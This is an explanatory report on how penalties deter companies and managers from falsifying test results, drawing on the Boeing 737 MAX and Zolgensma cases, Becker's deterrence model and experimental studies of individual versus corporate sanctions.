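In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charge while the company meets conditions. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. Prosecutors said Boeing had cooperated late, according to PubKGroup. But they attributed the deception to particular individuals and concluded it was not pervasive, so they did not require an independent monitor.

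Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* lists two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four counts of wire fraud, with a maximum of 20 years in prison for each wire fraud count. The court dismissed the aircraft parts counts before the trial, according to FlightGlobal. In March 2022, a jury deliberated for less than two hours before acquitting Forkner of wire fraud.

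Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS and that Boeing and the FAA were using him as a scapegoat. Prosecutors relied heavily on the message about lying to regulators, but the word "unknowingly" in it helped the defence by showing that Forkner had given the FAA outdated information by mistake. To convict him, the jury also had to believe that he later kept quiet on purpose and meant to defraud Boeing's customers. One juror saw a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to Godlewski's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case*.

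Boeing had admitted that its chief technical pilot deceived the FAA, but a jury later acquitted him of fraud. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the charges were different and a company can settle by accepting an account that blames former employees, who have no part in the negotiation. An employee facing prison has a strong reason to contest that account.

### How Boeing avoided a conviction

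In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement because its anti-fraud programme did not adequately cover its factories. Boeing must certify to the FAA that each aircraft is airworthy, and it bases that certification on records in which workers stamp each step as complete. In April 2024 Boeing had disclosed that workers at its South Carolina plant had stamped steps they had not finished.

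Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty. The judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal in December, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of independent monitor. A trial was due to begin on 23 June 2025, but in May prosecutors agreed to drop the case, which Claims Journal's *US Asks Judge to Dismiss Criminal Charge Over Boeing 737 Max Crashes* (2025) called a notable reversal.

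In return, Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. Money it had spent on these programmes since July 2024 could count towards the $455 million. Boeing would hire a compliance consultant it chose itself instead of having a monitor.

Together with the 2021 payment, the penalty came to $487.2 million. Prosecutors called this the legal maximum because it was twice the $243.6 million that Boeing had saved on simulator training. But the maximum can also be set at twice the victims' loss. That would be about $3.5 billion if the $1.77 billion for the airlines fairly measured their loss from the fraud. Some of the families disputed the government's calculation, but the judge did not rule on it.

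O'Connor had also presided over Forkner's trial. He dismissed the charge against Boeing in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), but rejected much of the government's reasoning. Prosecutors had cited Forkner's acquittal as a sign that they might lose. O'Connor called the claim that a trial would be risky "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the crime. He also thought it made little sense to trust Boeing to choose its own consultant after the government had insisted that the company could not reform without a monitor.

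O'Connor granted the dismissal because a federal judge may not overrule prosecutors just because they made a poor decision. He could have refused only if the prosecutors had acted in bad faith, given no real reasons or ignored the victims' rights. An appeals court rejected the families' challenges in March 2026 and refused to rehear them in May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

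### Changes in enforcement policy in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, about two weeks before signing the Boeing agreement, the Justice Department's Criminal Division promised not to prosecute companies that report their own crimes, cooperate fully and put things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances. It also told prosecutors to require monitors only where the benefits outweigh the costs. The promise did not cover Boeing, which had not reported its own offence, but the decision not to require a monitor was consistent with this wider change in policy.

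In January 2026 the department also announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostics. This mainly helps workshops that disable emission controls on vehicles already sold, and companies that sell the parts for doing so. Tampering is still illegal and can still lead to civil penalties.

There is less sign of leniency towards manufacturers that lie to obtain a certificate. Prosecutors charged Hino five days before Donald Trump took office in January 2025. The new administration could have sought softer terms, but it went ahead with the plea two months later (Claims Journal, *Toyota’s Hino Motors Pleads Guilty to US Emissions Fraud, Fined $1.6B*, 2025). Still, Hino had already signed the agreement, so the case is weak evidence of whether the department would bring a similar one.

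The department defended its settlement with Boeing by telling the court that the agreement secured benefits from the company "immediately" and avoided the uncertainty of a trial, according to ch-aviation (2025). Some of the victims' families supported it. The promise to companies that confess is also reasonable, because regulators rarely discover falsified data by themselves, and a company has little reason to come forward if it expects to be prosecuted anyway.

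The families who opposed the Boeing agreement said the company was buying its way out of a conviction. They also argued that the time limit for bringing charges had expired, so prosecutors could not revive the case if Boeing broke its promises again. If they are right about the time limit, this agreement has much less force than the earlier one, which Boeing broke.

### Why AveXis paid nothing

AveXis, a subsidiary of the Swiss drug company Novartis, made Zolgensma, a gene therapy for children with spinal muscular atrophy. On 14 March 2019 someone inside the company alleged that data in the Zolgensma application to the FDA had been manipulated. Novartis confirmed the allegation internally but kept investigating instead of telling the agency, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA lets Novartis off the hook in Zolgensma data manipulation*. The FDA approved Zolgensma on 24 May, and Novartis reported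 the problem 35 days later.

The FDA reacted angrily, pointing out publicly that AveXis had known about the manipulation before the approval and raising the possibility of civil or criminal penalties. AveXis (2019) replied that it had wanted to give regulators a complete and accurate assessment, and that the problem affected very little data and did not affect the product's safety or effectiveness.

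In March 2020 the FDA closed the case without regulatory action (Brennan, 2020, *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action*). It had inspected the company's laboratory, reviewed its corrective measures and decided to let the company handle any remaining problems. The Pink Sheet's *US FDA Decides Against Zolgensma Data Integrity Penalties As Novartis Bureaucratizes AveXis* lists, among the reasons, that the manipulation had not affected the product's quality. The agency still considered Zolgensma safe and effective.

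These are good reasons for keeping the drug on the market, since withdrawing it would have hurt sick children, but weaker reasons for imposing no penalty. A false statement can be a crime even if it did not change the agency's decision, and a fine would not have kept Zolgensma from patients. AveXis also benefited from the delay, because it got its approval without first having to explain the data. Novartis later promised to tell the FDA within five business days of any allegation about data that could affect a pending application, according to BioSpace's *Kaspar Brothers Impeded Internal Investigation into Data Manipulation, Novartis Claims*. Under that rule, the agency would have learned of the allegation about two months before it approved the drug.

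### What explains the differences?

Prosecutors convicted Hino but not Cummins, probably because intent was easier to prove at Hino. An engineer who reports a test that never took place has no innocent explanation. Software that changes emission controls can be legal, so prosecutors would have had to show that people at Cummins knew theirs was not. California's attorney general said that Cummins had acted knowingly, but the civil settlement did not require anyone to prove it. Boeing also avoided conviction, but difficulty proving intent does not explain why, because the company had admitted intent.

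Cooperation explains less of the difference in punishment than prosecutors' announcements suggest. FCA US received credit for cooperating and still had to plead guilty, while Boeing cooperated late and got a deferred prosecution agreement. To explain the difference, prosecutors also said that FCA US had been slow to fix the problems behind its fraud, and that they believed a few people were responsible for Boeing's deception.

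Volkswagen's cover-up helps to explain why it paid so much and why one of its managers received a seven-year sentence. Volkswagen was the only one of these companies to plead guilty to obstruction. But lying to investigators did not always bring a heavy sentence. Palma lied to them and was sentenced to a single day. Hino, which was not charged with obstruction, paid more per vehicle than Volkswagen.

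The Boeing case is the best evidence that prosecutors' policy matters, because the government's position changed while the original offence stayed the same. Prosecutors deferred the charge under an agreement in 2021, demanded a guilty plea in 2024 because Boeing had breached that agreement, and dropped the case in 2025. The government attributed its decision to drop the case partly to improvements in Boeing's compliance programme and closer supervision by the FAA, but it had less than a year of new evidence since demanding the plea. A new administration with a different view of corporate prosecutions is at least as likely an explanation. Boeing's importance as a government contractor may also have influenced the decision, although prosecutors did not cite it.

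## How large and how likely must a penalty be to make lying unprofitable?

The penalties for the companies described so far ranged from nothing to several billion dollars. Whether a penalty is large enough to deter lying depends on how much the company would gain from the lie and how likely it is to be punished. If a false test report is worth $500 million to a company and the chance of punishment is 10%, the penalty has to reach $5 billion before lying stops being profitable. Even then, a manager may profit from the lie, because a manager's gains and risks differ from the company's.

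### Becker's condition

This reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker. In his essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), he assumed that people commit an offence when they expect it to benefit them more than any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits.

Let G be the company's gain from lying, F the penalty, and p the chance that the company has to pay it. A company that lies collects G and loses F with probability p, so on average it makes

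G − p × F

more than it would by telling the truth. Lying therefore does not pay if

p × F ≥ G

A penalty deters lying if the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of punishment (p), is at least as large as the gain from lying (G). The smallest penalty that deters is therefore G/p. With a gain of $500 million and a 10% chance of punishment, that is $500 million ÷ 0.1, or $5 billion.

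Each of the three quantities is easy to misjudge. The gain is only the extra profit compared with an honest report, such as the money the company saved by avoiding a redesign. The penalty is everything the company loses when the lie is exposed, including fines, compensation and lost sales. In Volkswagen's case, the fine was a small part of that total. The chance of punishment, p, is the chance that someone discovers the lie multiplied by the chance that the authorities can then prove it. If one lie in five is discovered and the authorities can prove half of those, p is 10%.

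The table gives the smallest penalty that would deter a company from lying to gain $500 million. The last column assumes the authorities also take back the gain. The company then keeps the $500 million only if it escapes punishment, so a smaller fine is enough to deter it.

| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed if the company keeps the gain | Fine needed if it also loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
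| 50% | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 33% | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 1% | $50 billion | $49.5 billion |

Under the American cap of twice the gain or loss, the largest criminal fine in this example is $1 billion, provided the loss is no larger than the gain. A fine of twice the gain, 2G, deters only if p × 2G is at least G, so the chance of punishment, p, must be at least one half. If the court also takes back the gain, the condition becomes p × 2G ≥ (1 − p) × G, and a chance of one third is enough. Few people who hide a lie inside a company's own laboratory would expect even that high a chance of punishment. Civil penalties and compensation can add some deterrence, but courts often impose less than the maximum fine. A fine smaller than the gain does not deter even a company certain to pay it, unless the company must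 also give up the gain.

Delay weakens the penalty further. For a company that discounts future costs at 7% a year, a $5 billion penalty due in ten years is equivalent to about $2.5 billion today. The penalty would have to be nearly $10 billion to deter the $500 million lie.

### Certainty or severity?

Under Becker's condition, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. But raising the chance requires more inspectors, investigators and court time, whereas a larger fine costs the state almost nothing to collect. It therefore seems cheapest to catch very few liars and impose very large fines on them.

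Raising the fine fails when the company cannot pay it. The legal scholar John Coffee called this the "deterrence trap" in *No Soul to Damn* (1981). He imagined a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from an offence with an 8% chance of discovery. To deter the offence, the fine would have to be $12.5 million, which is more than the company has. Raising it to $50 million would make no difference, because the company can lose only what it owns. If inspectors could raise the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of $2 million would be enough.

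The effect of a penalty also depends on attitudes to risk. Becker showed that people who dislike risk are deterred more by a larger penalty than by a higher chance of punishment, and that the reverse is true of people who enjoy risk. Coffee cited role-playing experiments in which business people accepted more risk when they decided in small groups than when they decided alone, but thought the groups might simply be more optimistic about their chances. In either case, a huge but unlikely fine may deter a company whose managers decide in meetings less than the formula implies.

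Becker asked how many offences a society should tolerate, given what it costs to prevent them. Many economists therefore recommend an expected penalty equal to the harm, so that companies offend only when they gain more than others lose. That makes sense for pollution, which is often a by-product of useful work, but less sense for false test reports, because the regulator needs the truth to find out how much harm the product does. The expected penalty for a false report should at least cover the gain, and it should be higher if the harm is greater.

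### What the condition means for someone reading a test report

A regulator or buyer usually cannot repeat the test but can often estimate what the speaker would gain and lose by lying about the result. A claim is credible when the speaker would lose more by lying than they would gain.

Suppose 100 carmakers each report on a new van, and 30 of the vans really fail. If lying is profitable and all 30 makers lie, the regulator receives 100 reports of a pass, of which 30% are false. If penalties deter 24 of the 30 from lying, the regulator receives 76 reports of a pass, of which 8% are false. Penalties therefore benefit honest companies by giving readers much more reason to believe their reports.

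Credibility can also vary between claims in the same report. A carmaker that admits its van failed a test is easy to believe, because it had nothing to gain by inventing the failure. A precise figure that an outsider could check is more credible than a general assurance of safety, because a lie would be easier to prove. But penalties are evidence only of honesty. A company that would lose billions by lying can still be wrong because its laboratory made a mistake.

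### Why the manager's sum is different

A company does not write its own test reports. A manager gains and loses different amounts from a lie, so the condition has to be worked out again for that person. Let b be the manager's personal benefit, such as a bonus or a job saved, and S the personal cost of punishment. If q is the chance that this particular manager is punished, lying does not pay for the manager if

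q × S ≥ b

Suppose the penalty for the $500 million lie is $6 billion and the chance of punishing the company is still 10%. The expected penalty is $600 million, so the company loses $100 million on average by lying. The manager responsible for the test would receive a $400,000 bonus if the product passed. If the authorities punish the company, they have a one-in-five chance of proving what the manager knew, so q, the manager's chance of being punished, is 2%. If punishment would cost the manager $5 million in fines, lost earnings and time in prison, the expected personal penalty is $100,000. The manager therefore gains $300,000 on average by lying, even though the company loses money.

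To deter the manager, the state would have to raise the personal cost to $20 million or the chance of punishment to 8%. A larger fine on the company would change neither number unless the company responded by watching its staff more closely.

A manager may also lie to avoid losing a job. Coffee described a middle manager who has a 50% chance of being dismissed for missing a profit target, but who could meet it by committing an offence with a 40% chance of detection. The manager may accept those odds even though the company would not, because a conviction of the company harms the manager only indirectly. Coffee suggested that a similar fear led an official at Allied Chemical to make false reports about the company's dumping of the pesticide Kepone. The official seems to have worried that the company would close the plant because of the cost of complying.

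Decades before Volkswagen's emissions scandal, Ford paid $7 million in civil and criminal penalties because its engineers had tampered with cars undergoing federal certification tests. Coffee doubted that senior managers had even tacitly approved, reasoning that such rigging could not stay hidden for long. But Volkswagen's software stayed hidden for years with supervisors' approval, so this inference is weaker than it seemed in 1981. A frightened middle manager can start the misconduct, and senior people may adopt it once it works.

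### When is it enough to fine the company?

Fining the company deters lying if the company can pass the threat on to its staff. A company that expects a large penalty has reason to dismiss liars, withhold their bonuses and require a second person to check test results. It may also be better than the state at identifying who changed a figure.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, gave an example in which the largest penalty a company can impose is too small to make an employee careful. The employee can cause an accident that does $500,000 of harm. Being careful takes effort that the employee values at $2,000 and lowers the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%, which prevents $15,000 of harm on average. The company pays for all the harm, so it wants the employee to be careful, but the most it can do after an accident is withhold the employee's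 wage of about $32,000. Being careless raises the chance of losing that wage by three percentage points, an average loss of about $970. Because that is less than the $2,000 of effort, the employee is careless.

If the state can fine the employee another $100,000, carelessness costs the employee about $4,000 on average, so the employee is better off being careful. The company also benefits. It has to raise wages to compensate employees for the risk of a fine, but fewer accidents reduce its total cost per employee from $50,000 to $38,000.

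The state can take more money from an employee than the employer can, partly because it can jail people who do not pay a criminal fine, which gives them a strong reason to borrow from relatives. When fines are still too small to deter violations, Polinsky and Shavell argue for threatening prison, provided its cost to society is low enough. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) likewise regard prison as a possible second-best option when an employee's limited assets or a legal cap keeps fines too low. Prison is expensive for society, but the state seldom has to use it if the threat deters people.

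A larger fine on the company would not solve this problem. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a company already liable for all the harm will do what it can to control its employees, so any further liability mainly raises its prices. But their model assumes that the company pays after every accident. Most lies are harder to detect than accidents, so the argument applies only once the company's fine has risen enough to make up for undetected lies.

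The opposite policy, punishing only individuals, also has problems. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, accept that this policy would generally be enough if everyone could pay for the harm they caused and responded rationally to threats. But few employees could pay for a large corporate fraud, and the state may find it costly to identify the culprits. A company that faces no penalty would also have little reason to help identify them. The case for punishing both the company and the individuals is therefore strongest when the sums are large and the culprits are hard to identify from outside, as they often are when a company tests its own products.

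### Short careers and other people's money

Personal sanctions are also useful because managers change jobs. Arlen and Kraakman point out that a manager who commits an offence may well have retired or moved to another company by the time it comes to light. If the chance of discovery is 3% a year, a lie has about a 26% chance of coming to light within ten years. If the manager leaves after three years, the chance of discovery before then is only about 9%. Prosecutors can charge a former manager as easily as a current one, whereas the company can no longer dismiss someone who has left, though it may still be able to sue.

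Basing managers' pay on long-run profits narrows the gap, because a later fine then reduces their pay. But this does not work well if managers change jobs often or the company cannot tell who was responsible. A manager who expects to lose the job anyway also has little long-run pay to protect.

Insurance and indemnity (a company's promise to cover a manager's legal costs and liabilities) weaken personal sanctions by moving the cost to someone else. According to *Legal Hazard* (2006), indemnifying executives against the consequences of criminal charges had been a mainstay of corporate life for fifty years. In the earlier example, punishment would cost the manager $5 million. If an insurer or employer covered $3 million of that, the expected personal penalty would fall from $100,000 to $40,000.

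Wagner argues in *Officers' and Directors' Liability Under German Law* that comprehensive insurance and weak enforcement offset the strict German rules under which companies can claim damages from their managers. Volkswagen's settlement with its former executives fits this description, since insurers paid most of the money.

Polinsky and Shavell would still allow insurance and indemnity if the company and the employee together pay for the full harm. The company then bears the cost of any carelessness that indemnity encourages, so it has reason to offer indemnity only when the benefit exceeds that cost. This argument is less convincing for lies that usually go undiscovered, because the company then expects to pay much less than the full harm. Prison may still deter a manager whose fines and legal bills someone else will pay, partly because no one else can serve the sentence.

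### Companies that would rather not know

Fining companies for their employees' lies can discourage the companies from looking for those lies, because internal checks deter some employees but also uncover offences that the authorities might otherwise have missed.

Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a company that has to choose whether to monitor its staff. Without monitoring, five employees commit an offence, and the authorities detect each offence with a probability of one fifth. If the fine per detected offence is F, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F, or F. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the probability of detection rises to one half. The company then expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F, or 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring. It is better off not monitoring, and raising the fine makes the difference larger.

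Arlen and Kraakman propose a high standard penalty, reduced for companies that monitor their staff and report what they find. The reduction has to be large enough to outweigh the extra detection that monitoring brings. If the standard fine in their example is $30 million and monitoring costs $3 million, the fine for a company that monitors can be at most $18 million, since 1.5 × $18 million + $3 million = $30 million. With a discount smaller than 40%, the company would be better off not monitoring. They would keep a substantial penalty even for companies that do everything right, so that these companies still bear the cost of the harm and have reason to prevent it.

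The threat of ruin can have a similar effect. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008) discusses the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a conviction in 2002 for destroying documents related to its client Enron. About 28,000 employees in the United States lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. A company can go out of business only once, so when ruin is already likely, further offences add little to its expected penalty. Suppose a large firm expects 50 offences, each with a 10% chance of leading to a fatal conviction, which makes its chance of ruin above 99%. If costly monitoring halves the number of offences, the chance of ruin is still about 93%, so the firm may decide that monitoring is not worth the money. With an ordinary fine for each offence, the same monitoring would halve the firm's expected fines.

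Few companies expect 50 fatal offences, so the effect will usually be weaker than in this example. It matters most for large, decentralised organisations that cannot realistically eliminate misconduct.

### How large should the discount for confessing be?

A lower penalty for confessing can encourage companies to report their own offences without encouraging them to offend. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the discount should be. An offender who stays silent expects to pay p × F. If the penalty for confessing is r, the offender does at least as well by confessing when

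r ≤ p × F

A company facing a 10% chance of a $5 billion penalty would confess in return for a guaranteed penalty of $500 million or slightly less. The guaranteed penalty is about 90% smaller, but the company's expected penalty is about $500 million either way, so lying is no more attractive than before. The regulator no longer has to investigate companies that have confessed, and companies that dislike risk benefit from knowing what they will pay.

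A much lower penalty for companies that confess can make lying profitable. If a company could keep a $500 million gain from lying and pay only $100 million after confessing, it would come out $400 million ahead. The Justice Department's 2025 promise not to prosecute companies that confess and remedy their misconduct therefore preserves deterrence only if the remedy costs a company about as much as it gained by lying.

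In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an offender decides whether to confess before knowing whether an investigation will follow. A real company, however, can lie, wait, and confess only if investigators come close. If they come close one time in ten and confessing still costs only $500 million, the expected cost of lying falls to $50 million, a tenth of the gain. The discount for confessing therefore has to shrink or disappear once an investigation has begun.

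A discount for the company may also not help the manager who lied. Confessing can save the company billions but send the manager to prison, so the person who knows most about the lie may have the strongest reason to keep it secret. Companies are more likely to confess if someone else, such as a compliance officer or an internal auditor, can find the problem and report it.

### The cost of punishing honest mistakes

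Severe penalties can reduce reporting if they also fall on people who made an honest mistake. Polinsky and Shavell, writing about accidents, warn that if courts sometimes wrongly find careful employees at fault, employees will take excessive precautions or avoid useful activities. The same reasoning applies to test reports.

Suppose a carmaker is deciding whether to publish the result of an optional test. Publishing would bring in $1 million in additional sales, but the result has a 2% chance of containing an unnoticed error. If the law imposes a $100 million fine for any false figure, the expected penalty for publishing is $2 million, so the company withholds the result. Where reporting is compulsory, it can respond by describing the results vaguely or by running fewer optional tests, since it cannot misreport what it never measured.

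Punishing only deliberate lies avoids this problem but makes lies harder to prove. If having to prove knowledge cuts the chance of punishment from 10% to 5%, the smallest penalty that deters the $500 million lie rises from $5 billion to $10 billion. Penalties for recklessness, like those in the generic-drug law, are a reasonable compromise, because they spare a manager who checked the report properly but was still wrong.

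When a company makes an honest mistake, a regulator can require a correction and take back any profit from the error. The company is then about as well off as if it had reported accurately, so it has little reason to test less or hide its results.

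## Does personal liability deter falsification better than corporate fines?

Nobody knows, because researchers have hardly studied falsified test results. The closest evidence concerns price-fixing, tax reports, financial fraud and regulatory violations in general. It suggests that punishment works better combined with inspections than alone, and that people cheat less when they could be caught. It does not show that threatening a manager works better than fining the company.

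### Do penalties reduce corporate offending at all?

The broadest survey of the evidence is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. The reviewers searched for every quantitative study of whether legal measures reduce offending by companies and their staff, and averaged the results for each type of measure.

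The table gives their averages for studies that compared people or companies with one another instead of following them over time. The studies report either a correlation (r), which runs from −1 to 1, or the difference between two groups in standard deviations (d). A positive number means less offending.

| Measure | Effect on individuals' offending | Effect on companies' offending |
|---|---|---|
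| Laws | Too few studies | d = 0.02 (5 results), just short of significance |
| Punitive sanctions | r = 0.03 (11 results), d = 0.03 (6 results), neither significant | r = 0.08 (10 results), d = 0.20 (5 results), neither significant |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | r = 0.10 (2 results), significant | d = 0.87 (8 results), significant; r = −0.06 (18 results), not significant |
| Several measures combined | r = 0.10 (5 results), significant | r = 0.11 (6 results), significant |

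Simpson and colleagues calculated 25 averages, including some for whole regions and for studies over time. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only the four marked in the table were statistically significant, and none of those was for punitive sanctions. Even the combined measures had a small effect, with a correlation of 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in offending.

Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues repeated the analysis in *What Works?* (2016) with 80 results from 58 studies and reached much the same conclusion. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, and it did so only in some types of study. Combinations of measures reduced offending by both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular inspections with some cooperation or teaching, backed by other measures.

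These results do not prove that punishment fails. Agencies tend to punish the companies that offend most, so a simple comparison can make a penalty look useless even if it works. The averages are also very imprecise. For punitive sanctions on companies, the average effect (d = 0.20) has a plausible range of −1.10 to 1.50, which includes both a large deterrent effect and a large harmful one. But the older and less rigorous studies tended to find more deterrence, so better research might well find less.

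The analyses also provide little evidence about whom to punish, because the table's columns group studies by whose offending the researchers measured, not by who paid the penalty. For example, a study of company fines could appear in the column for individuals if the researchers asked managers whether such a fine would stop them from breaking the law.

### The missing crime rate

A more basic problem is that nobody knows how much corporate crime there is. Police statistics and victim surveys give a rough idea of how common burglary is, but a falsified test has no victim who notices it at the time. Buell (2024), in *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, considers a large study of deterrence in business virtually impossible for this reason. If convictions double, offending may have risen, or prosecutors may have caught a larger share of offenders.

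Without a direct measure of corporate crime, Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin used proxies in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (2021), including banks' reports of suspicious transactions and complaints to regulators from consumers and whistleblowers. These had increased over the previous decade, as one would expect if penalties were too weak. But people may also have become more willing to complain, and Lund and Sarin accept that their measures may not match the true level of crime.

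Falsified tests are one of the few corporate offences for which a better measure of deterrence is possible. A regulator can retest a random sample of products and compare the results with what the makers reported. Doing this before and after a change in penalties would show whether false reports became rarer. The EPA's confirmatory tests come close, but the agency would have to choose the vehicles at random and use tests that the makers could not anticipate.

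### What happens when colleagues share the penalty?

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of undetected crime because researchers see every choice, but the participants play for small sums and none of them risks prison.

Huo and Sooy, in *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations*, recruited 369 people, with an average age of about 19, through a Canadian business school. They put them in groups of a manager, a coworker and an investor. The rules required the manager to pass the company's whole profit to the investor. The manager could instead pass on 80%, which broke the rule but was too minor for the authorities to punish, or pass on nothing. Half of the managers who passed on nothing could expect an audit and a fine.

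In one version of the game, only the manager paid the fine. In the other, the coworker also paid the same amount, despite gaining nothing from the cheating. Before the managers chose, Huo and Sooy had them name the company and guess advertising slogans with their coworkers, so that they would feel some loyalty.

| Manager's choice | Only the manager fined | Manager and coworker fined |
|---|---|---|
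| Passed on everything | 16 of 68 (24%) | 5 of 55 (9%) |
| Passed on 80% | 32 of 68 (47%) | 39 of 55 (71%) |
| Passed on nothing | 20 of 68 (29%) | 11 of 55 (20%) |

When a coworker would share any fine, more managers chose the dishonest but safe option, and fewer were fully honest. Huo and Sooy's explanation is that a manager who kept 20% could think of it as protecting a coworker from a fine instead of taking money from an investor. In a questionnaire afterwards, managers who faced the fine alone expressed concern for the investor, while those who shared it expressed concern for the coworker. When the other participants were asked what they would have done as managers, their answers showed the opposite pattern.

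Huo and Sooy conclude that penalties on firms can lower the quality of compliance, but their own figures support a milder reading. Investors do not appear to have been worse off when the coworker faced a fine as well as the manager. They received about 66% of the profit on average, compared with 61% when only the manager faced a fine, because fewer managers kept everything. The difference in the averages and the difference in how many managers kept everything could both easily be due to chance.

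The results also show the limits of Becker's condition, under which people cheat whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. In every version of the game, managers would have earned the most on average by keeping everything, even after the fine, but only a quarter of them did.

The 80% option closely resembles selective reporting in self-certification. A carmaker that runs six tests and reports only the two that passed may comply with the letter of the rules while misleading the regulator. If the experiment is a guide, a large corporate fine for outright falsification could push engineers towards selective reporting, which they could see as protecting the company. A rule requiring carmakers to report every result would make selective reporting a violation too.

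A larger experiment found that sharing the penalty made people more honest. In *The Effect of Individual and Group Punishment on Individual and Group-Based Dishonesty* (2026), Zickfeld, Tønnesen and colleagues had 702 people in Britain play the accountants of invented companies, in groups of three. Over five rounds, participants reported the company's income for tax and could earn more by understating it. The researchers published their design and predictions before collecting data, so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

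Some participants faced no audits, while others faced a 30% chance of one, with a penalty for either the person who had cheated or the whole group. The risk of an audit raised compliance by 14.2 percentage points. Punishing the group rather than the individual raised it by another 5.6 points, a small effect.

Participants cheated less under the group penalty, presumably because they did not want others to pay for their cheating. They did so even though the group penalty was a weaker financial threat. It depended on the average of the three reports, so honest colleagues reduced what a cheat had to pay. Under one set of assumptions in the research plan, a participant who reported no income could expect to earn 13% more than an honest one under individual punishment and 29% more under group punishment.

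A difference in penalty rules helps reconcile the two experiments. In both, people tried to spare their colleagues a penalty. Huo and Sooy's managers could do that by cheating only a little, but in the tax game an audit led to a penalty for any understatement, so only an honest report was safe.

Neither experiment tested an ordinary corporate fine, where the manager who cheated may pay nothing. In Huo and Sooy's game the cheating manager always paid in full, and in the tax game the cheater always paid at least a share. The experiments are therefore better evidence about adding a corporate fine to a personal one than about choosing between them.

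Loyalty to two colleagues may also be stronger than loyalty to a company of 600,000. Zickfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Jiang and Villeval in which groups of six, all facing group punishment, were more dishonest than groups of three. Working for a group's benefit did not make Zickfeld and colleagues' own participants more dishonest, probably because they could not talk to each other, according to Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group—not just the individual*. Engineers who rig a test together can talk and reassure each other that nobody will find out.

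### Price-fixing in the laboratory

Price-fixing is a useful comparison because countries punish it differently. European rules mostly target companies and other legal entities (Boulu-Reshef and Monnier, 2019), while the United States also imprisons managers. In *How do antitrust regimes impact on cartel formation and managers' labor market?*, Fonseca, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 576 participants at the University of Exeter.

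Participants played managers of four competing companies. Each earned a fixed salary plus a share of the company's revenue, and could earn more if all four agreed to talk and then set a high price. In two versions of the game, an authority had a 20% chance of checking each market in each round. If it caught a cartel, the managers lost 35% of their revenue-based pay under the "fine the firm" rule, or 35% of their total pay under the "prosecute the manager" rule.

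Fonseca and colleagues conclude that managers collude less when they face prosecution, but their direct comparison of prosecution with corporate fines only weakly supports this. Managers formed clearly fewer cartels under prosecution than with no law. The difference between prosecution and corporate fines appeared in the first round of sessions but not the second, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers combined the two rounds.

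Any difference between the effects of the two penalties would also be hard to interpret. Both came out of the manager's pay, with prosecution taking more, so the experiment compares a larger personal loss with a smaller one. It leaves out what may matter most about prosecution, such as the fear of prison and the shame of a conviction, so Fonseca and colleagues think the real effect is probably larger.

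The experiment also tested how owners might respond. After playing managers, half of the participants chose a contract that would pay future managers either 2% or 20% of revenue. Only 36% chose the 20% contract when there was no law against cartels, compared with 58% when the law prosecuted managers and 61% when it fined firms. Many said they wanted to encourage collusion. This suggests that a company could offset a personal penalty by paying its managers more for the risk. But 58% also chose the 20% contract in a version where managers could not talk to each other, so the law may not explain the choice. The 20% contract also did not produce more cartels.

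Another experiment, at the University of Paris 1, compared several personal sanctions. Pairs of participants could double their earnings from 10 to 20 by forming a cartel, in some sessions at a third person's expense. Everyone caught paid a fine of 5, 10 or 15. Under "forced compliance", the pair also could not form a cartel in the next round. Under "exclusion", they could not play the next round and earned nothing in it. A "leniency" rule cancelled the fine of whoever reported the cartel first. The 192 decision-makers made 96 choices each.

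Participants chose the cartel 62% of the time with only a fine, 65% with leniency, 52% with forced compliance and 42% with exclusion. Forced compliance and exclusion lowered the rate partly because they sometimes barred participants from choosing the cartel. When participants were free to choose, they chose it 59% of the time under forced compliance, not much less than with a fine alone, and 45% of the time under exclusion, so exclusion did deter them.

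Exclusion resembles the FDA's debarment, and this is the best experimental evidence in its favour. But exclusion also cost more than a fine alone, since it took away a round's earnings. The size of the loss mattered at least as much as its form. Raising the fine from 5 to 15 without exclusion cut the share of cartel choices from 74% to 44%, while adding exclusion to the fine of 5 cut it only to 53%.

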